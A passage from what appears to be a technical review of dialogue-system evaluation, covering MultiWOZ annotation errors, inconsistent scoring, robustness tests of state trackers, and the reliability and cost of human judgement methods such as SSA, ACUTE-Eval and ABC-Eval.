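Scores also depend on the matching rule. In one dialogue, the gold state has the hotel name "huntingdon marriott", but SimpleTOD predicted "huntingdon marriott hotel", the form used in the conversation. Exact matching counts this as an error. When Qian and colleagues accepted near-identical spellings, the BART tracker's score on their corrected data rose from 67.4 to 72.3 percent.

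### Thirteen systems under one script

Scores for replies could diverge even more, because researchers had to agree on more steps. Nekvinda and Dušek compared 13 systems, seven that worked end to end and six that focused on choosing and wording replies, and found five styles of delexicalisation. The style affects BLEU because the script treats placeholders as words. If one system writes NAME for every venue and another uses separate placeholders for hotels and restaurants, the first has fewer ways to be wrong. Each system also needs a version of the clerk's replies in its own style, so the two are scored against different texts.

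The scripts also matched offers to goals by different rules, and some setups used ground-truth data during the evaluation. These differences matter most when a paper compares its own system's scores with scores copied from earlier papers, because a difference in evaluation method then looks like a difference in quality.

Nekvinda and Dušek rescored all 13 systems under conditions as equal as they could make them. DAMD's Success rate fell 12.8 points, from the 60.4 percent its developers had reported to 47.6 percent, and UBAR's Inform rate fell 12.3 points, from 95.7 to 83.4 percent. The systems had not changed, so the drops came from differences in how people ran and scored the test. The drops are larger than most of the improvements a new paper would report. Nekvinda and Dušek concluded that readers can't directly compare the reported scores, and they released their scoring scripts.

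### When a gain of one or two points means something

Chance alone can produce a small gain. The test set has 1,000 dialogues, so a two-point gain in Success is a difference of 20 dialogues. Suppose a new system succeeds in 110 dialogues where the old one fails, and fails in 90 where the old one succeeds. If the systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in six. Joint goal accuracy covers more than 7,000 turns, but errors carry over from turn to turn, so the turns are far from independent tests.

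Most neural systems start training from random settings, so two runs of the same program also give slightly different trackers. Qian and colleagues report spreads of 0.2 to 1.0 points between runs. They treated SimpleTOD and the BART tracker as statistically indistinguishable on version 2.2, where the scores were 53.6 and 56.0 percent. On their corrected labels, the difference was more than five points.

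A gain of one or two points can still be informative if one group ran both systems on the same version, with the same preparation and script, and the gain held up over several training runs. Developers who test two variants of their own system can easily meet these conditions. *Beyond More Context* (2025) partly meets them by reporting the mean and spread of three runs. A lead of that size between scores from different papers is very weak evidence, because differences in preparation alone can account for it. The 2024 system with offline reinforcement learning beat UBAR by 0.84 points on the combined score, which is too small a difference to rank the two.

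### How much the repairs have settled

In MultiWOZ's defence, researchers found these faults themselves and published remedies. Anyone can now test a tracker on version 2.4, whose labels the students clearly preferred, and score replies with Nekvinda and Dušek's scripts. A new comparison that does both avoids much of the trouble described above.

Some label errors remain, and version 2.2 has many. *MultiWOZ-DF* (2022) describes a program that rebuilt each state from that version's dialogue acts, which people had labelled separately. The rebuilt state disagreed with the gold state in almost 15 percent of test turns. The program's developers checked 25 mismatched dialogues from the development set by hand and found that human labelling errors explained every one.

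Version 2.4 has fewer errors, but *A Two-dimensional Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracking Evaluation Method using GPT-4* (2024) gives examples of those that remain. A tracker that recorded the restaurant "slug and lettuce" was marked wrong because the gold label begins with "the". In another dialogue, the user accepts a recommendation of All Saints Church, but the gold state omits the name. Ye and colleagues expected some errors to remain, and they point out that some requests have no single right label. A user who says that a hotel "does not need to have internet" may want a hotel without it or may not mind.

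Remaining label errors matter more as systems improve. *Benchmarks Underestimate the Readiness of Multi-lingual Dialogue Agents* (2024) reports a manual check of translations of RiSAWOZ, a Chinese dataset similar to MultiWOZ. Between 4 and almost 20 percent of the gold labels were wrong, depending on the language, while the language model's true error rate was 3.2 to 11 percent. When the labels contain about as many mistakes as the system's output, a higher score may only mean that the system matches more of the faulty labels.

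Researchers have been slow to settle on one version of MultiWOZ. *Diable* (2023) notes that the many versions and cleaning procedures make it difficult to compare published results fairly, and tests its tracker on three versions. *Learning LLM Preference over Intra-Dialogue Pairs* (2025) reports that correcting the labels took four further versions. *Know Your Mistakes* (2025) uses version 2.4 because it has fewer errors, and *Beyond More Context* uses it too.

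Other papers still use older versions of the dataset. *Spec-TOD* (2025) and *DarwinTOD* (2026) use versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and *ESAinsTOD* (2026) uses 2.0 and 2.1. *GEM* (2026) uses 2.2 on the ground that it is still widely used, which allows direct comparison with earlier results. That is a sensible reason for any single paper, but it keeps the older labels in use.

Papers vary at least as much in how they report Inform and Success. Spec-TOD and *Empowering LLMs in Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2025) keep the traditional measures and the combined formula. *Collaborative and Proactive Management of Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) takes Inform and Success from an existing evaluation method but drops BLEU, and reports the average of the two rates as an "updated" combined score.

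ESAinsTOD calculates Inform by searching the database with the system's predicted state and comparing the result with what the gold state would retrieve. An error in the gold state can therefore count against the system even when its offer suits the user. In *MAC* (2025), the language model GPT-4o judges whether the system met every requirement in the user's goal. The paper gives both the average and the best of five runs, and the best run will look better than a typical one.

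*TRACER* (2026) describes a program for predicting early in a dialogue whether the dialogue will fail. This requires a success label for each recorded dialogue. In the hotel, restaurant and train domains, the label depends on whether the clerk confirmed at least one booking. All of these papers use the word "success", but their percentages can't be compared with one another.

People who use MultiWOZ for other purposes now plan for bad labels. *TPBench* (2026) tests how well programs can shorten a dialogue without losing the details needed later. It takes its answers from the states in version 2.2 and checks for values that appear in the annotation but not in the conversation.

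## What can a system get right without following the conversation?

Even with perfect labels, a system could score well without following the conversation, by predicting the answers from patterns in its training data. Several groups have checked for this by changing the names in the test dialogues, rewriting what the users ask for, or withholding the earlier part of the conversation. Trackers became much less accurate when names and requests changed. Programs that predict the clerk's next step did almost as well when most of the conversation was missing. Some of what people do in conversation also does not fit in a list of slots, so no test of a tracker can measure it.

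### Familiar goals and familiar names

Nekvinda and Dušek found that 174 of the 1,000 test goals, which are the instructions given to the tourist, also occur in MultiWOZ's training or development data. Every slot-value pair in the test set also appears in the training data, and only 12 combinations of domain, slot and value are new. A system could in theory memorise the whole database instead of searching it.

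Li, Yavuz and colleagues (2020), in *CoCo*, counted differently and did find a few new names in the test data. By their count, the training data covers between 95.6 and 99.5 percent of the test values for venue names and for the places where taxis and trains start and finish.

Some values are also far more common than others. Qian and colleagues found that Cambridge is the destination in about half of the train dialogues, although there are 13 possible destinations. In one dialogue, a user asked for a train on Wednesday, and SimpleTOD recorded the day correctly but added Cambridge as the destination, which nobody had mentioned. The slot for hotel internet has the value "yes" 10,023 times, "no" 326 times and "free" 9 times, so a tracker that always answered "yes" when the slot was filled would be right about 97 percent of the time.

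To measure how much trackers depend on familiar names, Qian and colleagues replaced the names in the test dialogues with unfamiliar ones from the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, so that "Bridge Guest House", for example, became "Best Western of Long Beach". The joint goal accuracy of their BART tracker fell from 56.0 to 27.0 percent. The abstract refers to a drop in "models", but the paper reports this test for only one. In one altered dialogue, the clerk offered the Hotel Kings Cross and the user accepted it. The tracker instead recorded the A and B Guest House, a name from the original data that appears nowhere in the conversation.

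The altered test also seems to have faults. In that dialogue, the gold state lists Saint John's College as well as the cinema the user asked about, but the altered conversation never mentions the college. Even a perfect tracker would be marked wrong on that turn. If this happened often, part of the 29 points comes from faults in the test, not in the tracker.

Qian and colleagues don't consider the imbalance itself an error, because it partly reflects the real world. A tourist office in Cambridge deals with the same hotels every day, and its developers could retrain the tracker when a new one opened. The drop matters more to anyone who takes 56 percent as a measure of how well the tracker can find a hotel's name in a sentence.

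### Changing what the user asks for

Li and colleagues went further and changed the requests themselves. Their method, whose name stands for controllable counterfactuals, rewrites one user turn at a time:

1. It takes a recorded user turn, the clerk's message before it, and the slots that the user's turn filled.
2. It drops some of those slots, gives others new values and adds further slots.
3. A language model trained on MultiWOZ 2.2 writes a new user turn that fits the clerk's message and expresses the changed slots.
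4. Two filters discard any sentence that omits a required value or mentions a slot that should not be there.

The correct label follows from the changed slots, so nobody has to annotate the new turn.

Adding slots matters because MultiWOZ users tended to mention the same details together. When they gave the number of people for a restaurant table, they usually gave the day or the time in the same message. The type of food made up only about 2 percent of the slots that accompanied the number of people. A tracker trained on MultiWOZ therefore gets very few examples of ordinary requests such as booking a Chinese restaurant for eight people.

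The group tested TRADE, SimpleTOD and TripPy, all trained on MultiWOZ 2.1. Translating the user turns into German and back to reword them lowered joint goal accuracy by at most 2 points. Substituting values that were missing from the training data lowered it by up to 11.8 points, and using names from outside MultiWOZ lowered it by about 10 more. In the hardest test, which used both outside names and rare combinations of slots, TRADE fell from 49.4 to 18.6 percent and TripPy from 61.3 to 35.5. Of TRADE's 18.6 points, 13.8 came from turns in which the user had added nothing, which the method does not change.

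New values and new combinations both lowered scores, though not equally for each tracker. In a slightly easier version of the test, TRADE scored 26.2 percent, and 34.1 percent when the method didn't replace values. TripPy scored 42.3 percent and improved most, to 50.4 percent, when the method didn't add slots.

To check whether faulty test sentences caused the drop, Li and colleagues had three people judge 100 turns of each kind. By majority vote, 82 percent of the turns with rare combinations seemed human, compared with 87 percent of the originals. The new turns matched their labels 96 percent of the time and the originals 85 percent, so labelling errors can't explain the drop. The check did not cover some sentences in the hardest test, which the program makes by swapping values in the original sentence when none of its new sentences passes the filters.

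Retraining reversed much of the drop in TripPy's score. After Li and colleagues added similar generated dialogues, with different names, to the training data, its score on the hardest test rose from 35.5 to 56.2 percent, and its score on the ordinary test rose slightly, from 61.3 to 62.6 percent. The weakness therefore came largely from the narrow range of the training dialogues, which developers can widen. But the same program wrote the new training sentences and the test sentences, so TripPy would probably score below 56.2 percent on unusual requests from people.

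### How little history the next step needs

These tests concern trackers, but Mosig, Vlasov and Nichol (2020), in *Where is the context?*, studied how well models predict the clerk's next action, such as recommending a venue or asking for a day. They turned each MultiWOZ dialogue into a series of events. A user event lists the slots the user filled, without their values, and a clerk event gives the type of action. They trained two neural models to predict the next action, first from the last ten events and then from only two, the user's latest message and the clerk's action before it.

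The better model had an F1 score of 0.51 on the test data with ten events and 0.47 with two. (F1 combines the share of predicted actions that are correct with the share of actual actions that the model predicts, and 1 is perfect.) The other model's score fell from 0.49 to 0.45. When it worked from the full text of the conversation, it scored 0.21 with ten events or two. This model had used much longer histories in other data, so Mosig and colleagues blame the dataset and describe its dialogues as nearly independent of their history.

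In one example, the clerk offers the University Arms Hotel in the centre or the Huntingdon Marriott in the west, and the user picks the University Arms for five nights. Someone who hasn't read the earlier turns can still predict that the clerk will ask for the day and the number of people.

The scores were low even with ten events. Mosig and colleagues traced this to differences between the clerks by writing a program that memorised every history and the action that followed it. Tested on the same data, the program scored only 0.84, because clerks with identical histories had acted differently. When several restaurants fit a request, one clerk recommends a favourite, another lists them all and a third asks for more detail, and a customer would find any of these natural.

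Mosig and colleagues added information about which venues were available, merged similar types of action, and removed most of the clerk's questions about whether the user needed anything else. The program still reached only 0.91. To reach 1, they had to discard every dialogue that conflicted with another, which left 1,691 of the 8,534 usable dialogues. On these, the better model scored 0.92 with ten events and 0.93 with two. This agrees with the first result, although the remaining dialogues are probably simpler than average.

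Mosig and colleagues attribute this to the workers having been asked to pretend to want something. People who have no interest in the hotel have no reason to compare it with an earlier one or ask why it costs so much, and they get paid when the dialogue is finished. The researchers suggest giving workers a situation and letting them explore the options themselves, though they offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it. They found the same pattern in part of another dataset, Taskmaster-1, where one person had written both sides of each dialogue. Those writers had no real need either, but the two datasets have too much else in common to single this out as the cause.

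The finding is also narrower than "history independent" suggests. There is still a small loss of four points, and the result covers only the type of the next action, with the values removed. A clerk who books the train to Birmingham in the third exchange still needs the day, which the user gave in the second.

### What people do that a slot list has to represent

What seems to be missing here is what psychologists call grounding. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, define it as the process by which people reach the shared belief that they have understood each other "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". A contribution to a conversation is complete only when the other person gives some evidence of having understood it, for instance with a nod, an "uh huh" or a fitting answer. In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have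 a car. She repeats his last words as a question, and answers no only after he says yes. Alan had not succeeded in asking his question until Barbara had checked what he said.

A dialogue state records at most the result of this process, but other designs can keep more. *Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis* (Bufe, Burkett and colleagues, 2020) describes a system developed at Microsoft that turns each user message into a short program. The steps of these programs form a growing graph, and whatever either side has mentioned or the system has looked up stays in the graph for later use. An operation called *refer* finds an earlier item, and one called *revise* copies an earlier request with one part replaced. If a request can't be carried out, the failure goes into the graph too, and the system can ask the user about it.

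Having described both designs, we can go through the main things people do to keep a conversation on track and see which ones can be recorded in slots.

Under joint goal accuracy, a system gets no credit for confirming what the user said. Suppose it asks whether the user said Friday, and the user says yes. The state contains "train day = Friday" both before and after the answer, so it doesn't show whether the user confirmed the day or the system guessed it. People put effort into confirming. Clark and Brennan report that customers who rang British directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70 percent of the time. In another example, one speaker gives an address as 49 Skipton Place, the other repeats it as 41, and the first corrects it. The early trackers that scored each possible reading could partly represent confirmation by raising a score after a yes.

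Slots handle the simplest kind of clarification well, because an empty slot shows what to ask for. The dataflow system does much the same when a user wants to create a meeting without naming it. Ambiguity is harder to handle. In an example from Bufe and colleagues, a user learns that Susan Chu and Susan Brown are coming to a meeting, then asks for Susan's email address. A slot for the person's name can contain one of them or stay empty, but an empty slot doesn't show that there are two candidates, which a good question would have to mention.

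A user asks what time Tuesday's planning meeting is, hears the answer, and says they meant the all-hands meeting. A slot list can replace one meeting with the other, but it doesn't contain the original question, and the correction doesn't mention a time. To repair the misunderstanding, the revise operation repeats the whole request with the new name, so the system answers with a time again.

A user may refer back to an earlier detail, for example by asking for a train on "the same day" as a restaurant booking. The tracker has to find the day, and the state can then hold it like any other value. This doesn't work when the user refers to something the clerk said. In the conversation about the Birmingham train, the clerk offered a 13:01 departure. If the user had asked for a train an hour later, the tracker would have needed a time that is not in the state. A dataflow graph represents "the day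 after that" as an instruction to find the date mentioned earlier and add one day.

Slots work best when a user changes their mind, because the next search uses the new value. But the old value is lost, so if the user wants to return to their first choice, the system has to find it again in the text. The dataflow system, by contrast, never deletes an earlier request.

When negotiating, a user may want a cheap hotel but be willing to pay more for a central one. The state can hold "cheap" and "centre", but not which matters more or what the user would trade for it. When a MultiWOZ goal includes a fallback, such as a second choice of cuisine, the state holds the first choice and later the second, but never that the user preferred the first. Dataflow doesn't fully solve this either, since Bufe and colleagues list lasting goals and preferences among the features their system might support in future.

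MultiWOZ's dialogue act labels cover a few of these moves, such as a clerk's request for a missing day, but tracking scores don't measure them.

### What the richer representation gained and cost

To test their design, Bufe and colleagues collected SMCalFlow, a set of 41,517 dialogues about calendars, weather, places and people. Workers playing the user received general scenarios instead of scripts and could ask for whatever they liked. The dialogues include 10,466 requests that the system could not handle at all, and MultiWOZ has no label for such requests.

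They then compared two versions of the same neural model, one that could use refer and revise and one that had to write out every request in full. The first produced the correct program in 66.5 percent of test turns and the second in 60.6 percent. The gap was widest, at 10.9 points, in turns where the user referred to something earlier.

In the same comparison on MultiWOZ 2.1, both versions had a joint goal accuracy of 46.7 percent. Bufe and colleagues attribute the lack of difference to the simpler references in MultiWOZ, which fits what Mosig and colleagues found. Developers who tested only on MultiWOZ would therefore have had little reason to build in either operation.

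The dataflow model did better against TRADE. TRADE's joint goal accuracy was almost as high, at 45.4 percent, but it got every turn right in only 16.8 percent of dialogues, while the dataflow model did so in 22.0 percent. Bufe and colleagues consider joint goal accuracy too forgiving, because the human clerk's next reply can help a tracker recover from a mistake.

Bufe and colleagues acknowledge that slots have historically been easier to label and to predict than the programs. Two further annotators reviewed every test dialogue and changed 25 percent of turns. The model's predictions were also hard to mark. When the group examined 100 turns that had been marked wrong, it judged 15 of the predictions to be acceptable alternatives and found 3 errors in the gold programs.

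Other researchers have tried to make the approach more accessible. *Simplifying Dataflow Dialogue Design* (2022) offers a simpler form of the SMCalFlow labels and a basic working system. It argues that dataflow deserves more attention than it gets. In *Dataflow Dialogue Generation*, Meron and Guimarães (2023) added a program that plays the user, so the system can generate both sides of a MultiWOZ conversation.

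### When slots may be enough

Slots can be defended using Clark and Brennan's own definition, because how much understanding people need depends on what they are trying to do. Someone who books the right train on the right day for the right number of people has most of what they came for, even if the conversation was clumsy. Developers can also add some of the missing behaviour with a fixed rule, such as reading every value back before taking payment. This seems a sound argument for building a narrow service around slots, but it is a weaker argument for trusting a tracker's score, since the tracker may have filled the slots correctly only because the same hotels were in its training data.

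Another objection to slots is that each new service needs a new form and new labelled dialogues. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) calls this the "ontology bottleneck". The Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, which Google researchers created, addresses it by giving each service a schema that lists its slots and tasks and describes them in ordinary language. The tracker reads these descriptions together with the conversation, so in principle it can work with a service it has never encountered.

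One part of *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (2019) tested trackers on the dataset. For most domains, the dataset includes several services that do similar things through different interfaces. *More Robust Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking via Tree-Based Paraphrase Ranking* (2023) reports that only 6 of the 21 schemas in the test set appear in training, and that 77 percent of the 4,201 test dialogues use a service that is new to the tracker. MultiWOZ's test set has no new services. The winning team reached a joint goal accuracy of 92 percent on familiar services and 85 percent on new ones, which looks like strong evidence that trackers can transfer what they learn.

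Lee, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found in *SGD-X* that the new services were less new than they seemed. A small group had written all the schemas in a uniform style, and 65 percent of the slot names in the "unseen" schemas also occur in the training schemas. Every description of a yes-or-no slot begins with either "Boolean flag" or "Whether". In practice, programmers at many companies would write such descriptions, each in their own way.

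To imitate this, Lee and colleagues had more than 400 crowd workers rewrite the 45 schemas. Some workers saw only a slot's description and invented a name for it, while others saw only the name and wrote a description. The group checked the results and assembled five versions of every schema, ordered from the closest to the original wording to the most distant. The dialogues stayed the same. Two trackers trained on the original schemas had these joint goal accuracies:

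| Tracker | Services | Original wording (%) | Average of five rewordings (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGP-DST | Seen in training | 80.1 | 60.7 | 24.3 |
| SGP-DST | New | 54.0 | 46.3 | 14.3 |
| T5DST | Seen in training | 89.7 | 79.3 | 11.6 |
| T5DST | New | 66.9 | 58.9 | 12.0 |

SGP-DST's performance fell more on familiar services than on new ones, which suggests that it had learned the exact wording of the schemas it trained on. Small changes in wording were enough to cause errors. When a user asked about the weather in Portland, T5DST filled in the slot when it was named "city" and described as "Name of the city", but left it empty when it was named "city name" and described as "Name of place".

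Lee and colleagues also measured how much a tracker's answers vary with the wording. For each turn, they divide the standard deviation of the five results (1 if the state is right, 0 if not) by their mean, then average over all turns. A turn adds 0 if the tracker is right under all five wordings, 0.56 if it is right under four, and 2.24 if it is right under only one. T5DST, the more accurate tracker, also varied less, with an average (multiplied by 100) of 40.4, compared with 51.9 for SGP-DST.

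As with the altered MultiWOZ dialogues, more varied training helped. Lee and colleagues translated the training schemas into Mandarin, Korean and Japanese and back, then trained on both versions. Although some translations were poor, including one that turned "amount" into "sheep", T5DST's overall accuracy on the reworded schemas rose from 64.0 to 70.8 percent, close to the 72.6 it scored on the original wording. *Description-Driven Task-Oriented Dialog Modeling* (2022) reports that trackers that rely on full descriptions are steadier than those that rely on slot names.

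Systems can therefore transfer to new services, though the challenge results overstated how well they do so. Researchers still use the dataset, including in *DarwinTOD*, and *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* connects the dataset's design to a current standard for describing outside tools to language models. The dataset is easier than MultiWOZ in one respect, because it specifies which services each dialogue will involve, whereas a MultiWOZ tracker has to be ready for any of its domains at every turn.

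## How do recruited judges rate conversations, and how well do they agree?

Slot scores leave out much of what people do to keep a conversation on track, so researchers have long asked people to judge systems as well. The ratings depend on who the judges are, whether they took part in the conversation, and what they have to decide. Two judges often disagree about a single conversation, but averages over many judgements can show which of two systems people prefer.

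### Predicting satisfaction from success and effort

Developers of early telephone systems could measure whether a caller got the right answer and how long it took, and they could ask the caller to fill in a survey. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed a formula that connects these measurements. Its main example compares two train timetable systems. Agent A asks the caller to confirm each item, as in "Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?" Agent B includes what it thinks it heard in its next question, so if it mishears Torino as Merano, it asks "At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Milano?" and the caller has to correct it. Earlier researchers had found that A completed more tasks but took about twice as long, and they couldn't say whether completion or speed mattered more.

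The PARADISE method lets users' satisfaction decide:

1. Experimenters give each user a task and write down the correct values, such as an evening departure from Torino.
2. They compare these with the values the user and the system ended up with, and calculate kappa, the agreement beyond chance. If 79.5 percent of values match and chance would produce 7.9 percent, kappa is (0.795 − 0.079) ÷ (1 − 0.079) = 0.777.
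3. They count the costs, such as the number of utterances and how many of them went on repairing misunderstandings.
4. Users fill in a satisfaction survey, and a linear regression finds the weights with which success and costs best predict their answers.

The result is a formula for performance:

performance = α × N(κ) − w₁ × N(c₁) − w₂ × N(c₂) − …

Here κ is task success, each c is a cost, and α and the w's are the weights. N converts a measurement into the number of standard deviations it lies above or below its mean, which puts κ and a count of utterances on the same scale.

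Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented results for 16 users. The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. It drops the number of utterances, which rises and falls almost exactly with the number of repairs. Agent A's average success is 0.24 standard deviations above the mean, and its repairs are 0.69 above:

0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44

Agent B scores +0.44 and comes out ahead, even though it fails more often, because repairs predicted these imaginary users' satisfaction better than success did. With so few users, the difference is just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold. The combined score for MultiWOZ also adds several measures together, but its weights are set by convention rather than derived from what users said.

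Researchers later applied PARADISE to three real systems: ELVIS for email, ANNIE for voice dialling and messages, and TOOT for train times. Deriu and colleagues report that it identified the factors that most influenced users' ratings and could predict those ratings. However, when researchers fitted the formula to one system and tested it on another, it predicted ratings much better for TOOT than for ANNIE. The method also could not tell different groups of users apart. Walker and colleagues had warned against using a formula on new tasks without testing it. They also noted that their success measure gives no extra credit for a better solution, such as an express train instead of a local one. According to the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), researchers now use PARADISE mostly as a reference point for newer methods, because modern chatbots are too complex for it.

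### Why word overlap could not replace judges

PARADISE requires a list of correct values, which a conversation about films or the weekend doesn't have. Developers of open-domain systems therefore borrowed BLEU and similar measures. These have the same weakness here as on MultiWOZ, because a good reply may share few words with the recorded one. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a system that accepts an invitation to see a film. Its reply would score 0 on BLEU because the person in the recorded conversation refused in entirely different words.

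Liu and colleagues compared these measures with people's ratings of replies in Twitter chat and in technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. The table gives Spearman correlations, where 1 means that a measure ranks the replies exactly as people do and 0 means no relation. METEOR is similar to BLEU but also counts synonyms as matches, and ROUGE is based on the longest sequence of words shared by the system's reply and the reference reply.

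| Measure | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, up to two-word phrases | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, up to four-word phrases | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Similarity of averaged word meanings | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Half of the judges against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the automatic measures correlated reliably with the ratings on Ubuntu. On Twitter, removing punctuation and very common words lowered the best correlation from 0.36 to 0.20. Single-word BLEU also favoured replies close in length to the recorded one, while people rated those replies and replies of other lengths almost equally, at 2.66 and 2.57. The judges look more consistent in the last row than they are individually, because it compares two groups, and averaging within a group hides much of the disagreement.

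### What the judges do

The most familiar method is a rating scale, often called a Likert scale. A judge reads a conversation, or takes part in one, and gives the system a mark from 1 to 5. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, used eight such scales, including relevance, consistency, emotional understanding and overall quality. Judges can give one mark per quality for the whole conversation, which captures their overall impression, or mark every reply, which shows where the conversation went wrong.

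A conversation's overall rating can differ from the average rating of its replies. Smith and colleagues had the same judges rate each reply as it came and then the whole conversation at the end. Ratings of later replies generally predicted the final rating better than ratings of early ones, probably because the judges remembered the later replies better.

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes a method Google researchers devised for their chatbot Meena, in which judges answer two yes-or-no questions about each reply. They first decide whether the reply makes sense in context, and should answer no if anything seems confusing, illogical or factually wrong. If it makes sense, they then decide whether it is specific to the conversation. When someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would fit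 dozens of other remarks. A reply about Roger Federer would count as specific.

The final score, the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA), is the average of the two percentages. To show why they needed the second question, Adiwardana and colleagues built a trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges found 70 percent of its replies sensible, compared with 62 percent for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. They found none of the program's replies specific, compared with 39 percent of DialoGPT's, so the program's SSA was 35 percent and DialoGPT's was 51 percent. People scored 86 percent, and the full version of Meena scored 79 percent.

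An average can hide differences in style. Two older chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, had the same SSA, though Mitsuku made more sense and Cleverbot was more specific. Answers to the two questions are also a poor guide to whether a conversation was worth having. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may favour Meena over XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot designed to keep users coming back over the long term.

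A third method avoids marks altogether. In Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, judges choose between two systems as follows:

1. The researchers collect conversations between each system and people.
2. A judge sees one conversation from each system side by side, with the systems' messages in colour and the people's in grey.
3. The judge answers one question, such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", and usually gives a short reason.
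4. The share of choices each system wins, over many judges and pairs, decides the comparison.

When judges compare conversations instead of scoring each one, they don't have to decide what counts as a 4, and researchers can reuse old conversations when a new system appears. But comparisons only rank systems against each other, so a system that wins every comparison can still be poor.

Li and colleagues also tested self-chat, a cheaper variant in which each system talks to itself and people only judge the resulting conversations. It gave the same ranking as conversations with people, with one exception. A system from the company Hugging Face came fourth of seven in conversations with people but last in self-chat, where its conversations quickly deteriorated. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), the paper on Facebook's BlenderBot family of chatbots, sensibly used self-chat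 for some design choices and conversations with people for the final evaluation.

In the fourth method, ABC-Eval, judges look for particular behaviours instead of giving opinions about quality. Finch and colleagues defined 16 behaviours, and a judge marks which ones occur in each of the chatbot's replies. Most are faults, such as ignoring what the user just said, contradicting an earlier statement, getting a fact wrong or violating common sense. Others are neutral or desirable, such as following up on the user's last remark. The researchers split the behaviours into eight small tasks so that no judge has to keep all 16 in mind.

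Before starting a task, judges label three practice conversations and see an explanation of every mistake. To continue, they must make fewer than two mistakes on the last one, or fewer than three for some tasks. The results are concrete enough for developers to act on. For example, across four chatbots, about 10 percent of replies ignored the user and 15 to 20 percent violated common sense.

### Which methods tell which systems apart

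Smith and colleagues tested five evaluation methods on chatbots that were deliberately similar. They compared BlenderBot3B, which has 2.7 billion parameters and a minimum reply length, with the same model without the minimum length, a much smaller model, and a model that lacked the final training on dialogue data. The table shows how often BlenderBot3B won when judges decided which system they would prefer for a long conversation. Two of the methods don't compare systems directly, so for those the researchers calculated how often BlenderBot3B's scores would beat the other system's.

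| What the judge does | Against no minimum length (%) | Against the smaller model (%) | Against no dialogue training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses between two replies at every turn | 74 | 49 | 93 |
| Chooses between two conversations with people | 77 | 56 | 70 |
| Chooses between two self-chats | 82 | 55 | 66 |
| Approves or rejects each reply | 55 | 59 | 64 |
| Rates the whole conversation from 1 to 5 | 58 | 60 | 71 |

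No rating method was best in every case. Judges readily noticed differences in length when they saw two systems side by side. Replies that made little sense in context were easier to notice for judges who were taking part in the conversation and had a better reply to compare. Judges had trouble telling the large and small models apart with any method, though rating whole conversations worked slightly better than the others.

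The figures for choosing at every turn are somewhat inflated. Smith and colleagues left out the first turn and counted only who won each conversation, because this gave BlenderBot3B the biggest lead. If every choice counts equally, 93 percent falls to 80, and 74 percent falls to 63. A bigger lead doesn't prove that a method is more accurate. Judges may favour long replies when they see them next to short ones, even if they would tire of them in a real conversation. Some judges who chose the shorter reply praised it as "simple" or "direct".

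Each pairwise method took about six hours of paid work to compare two systems on one question. Collecting both kinds of single-system score took 4.4 hours per system and covered all three questions. For four systems, comparing all six pairs on one question would therefore take about 36 hours, while rating each system separately would take about 18. But the separate ratings depended heavily on the day researchers collected them, so Smith and colleagues had to test all four systems at the same time, and it would not be safe to compare a new system's rating with an old one's.

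Other studies also give mixed evidence that pairwise choice is more sensitive than ratings. Li and colleagues looked at nine pairs of systems that earlier papers had rated for how engaging they were. The ratings differed significantly for five pairs. ACUTE-Eval, a pairwise method, found significant differences for all nine pairs when it used self-chats, but for only three when it used conversations with people. On other questions, it did at least as well as the ratings.

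Finch and colleagues found that pairwise choice was the least sensitive of the methods they tried. They collected 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, each about 30 messages long. The last column below averages their results over all the qualities or behaviours in each method, using samples of 32 conversations per chatbot or 32 comparisons for each of the six pairs of chatbots. The costs assume pay of 20 dollars an hour.

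| Method | Minutes per conversation or comparison | Cost for the full set (US dollars) | Pairs of chatbots separated, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating whole conversations | 2.8 | 374 | 2.3 |
| Choosing between conversations | 4.4 | 290 | 0.8 |
| Rating every reply | 19.9 | 2,658 | 3.3 |
| Labelling all 16 behaviours | 25.6 | 3,414 | 3.3 |

On average, a behaviour label was about as sensitive as a rating of every reply. Finch and colleagues then dropped the weaker labels, which cut the time to 15.2 minutes and made their method cheaper than rating every reply. For overall quality they still recommend rating whole conversations, which costs so much less that researchers could rate many more. The main benefit of paying more for labels is learning what went wrong.

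A measure can separate systems well without measuring what users care about. Factual errors distinguished all six pairs of chatbots, but neither correct nor incorrect use of facts did much to predict how the students rated their conversations. Violations of common sense were among the best predictors of the ratings but separated only two pairs. Self-contradiction and lack of empathy predicted the ratings well, and each separated five pairs.

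### How far judges agree

Most of these researchers measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement, but it works with any number of judges and can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. Under a common guideline, alpha should be at least 0.67 before researchers draw even tentative conclusions. Judgements of open conversation rarely reach that level.

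Five workers judged each of Meena's replies. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.42 on whether a reply made sense and 0.30 on whether it was specific. Adiwardana and colleagues consider this agreement reasonable because the questions are subjective and they report only averages over many replies. In their pilot studies, more subjective questions lowered agreement.

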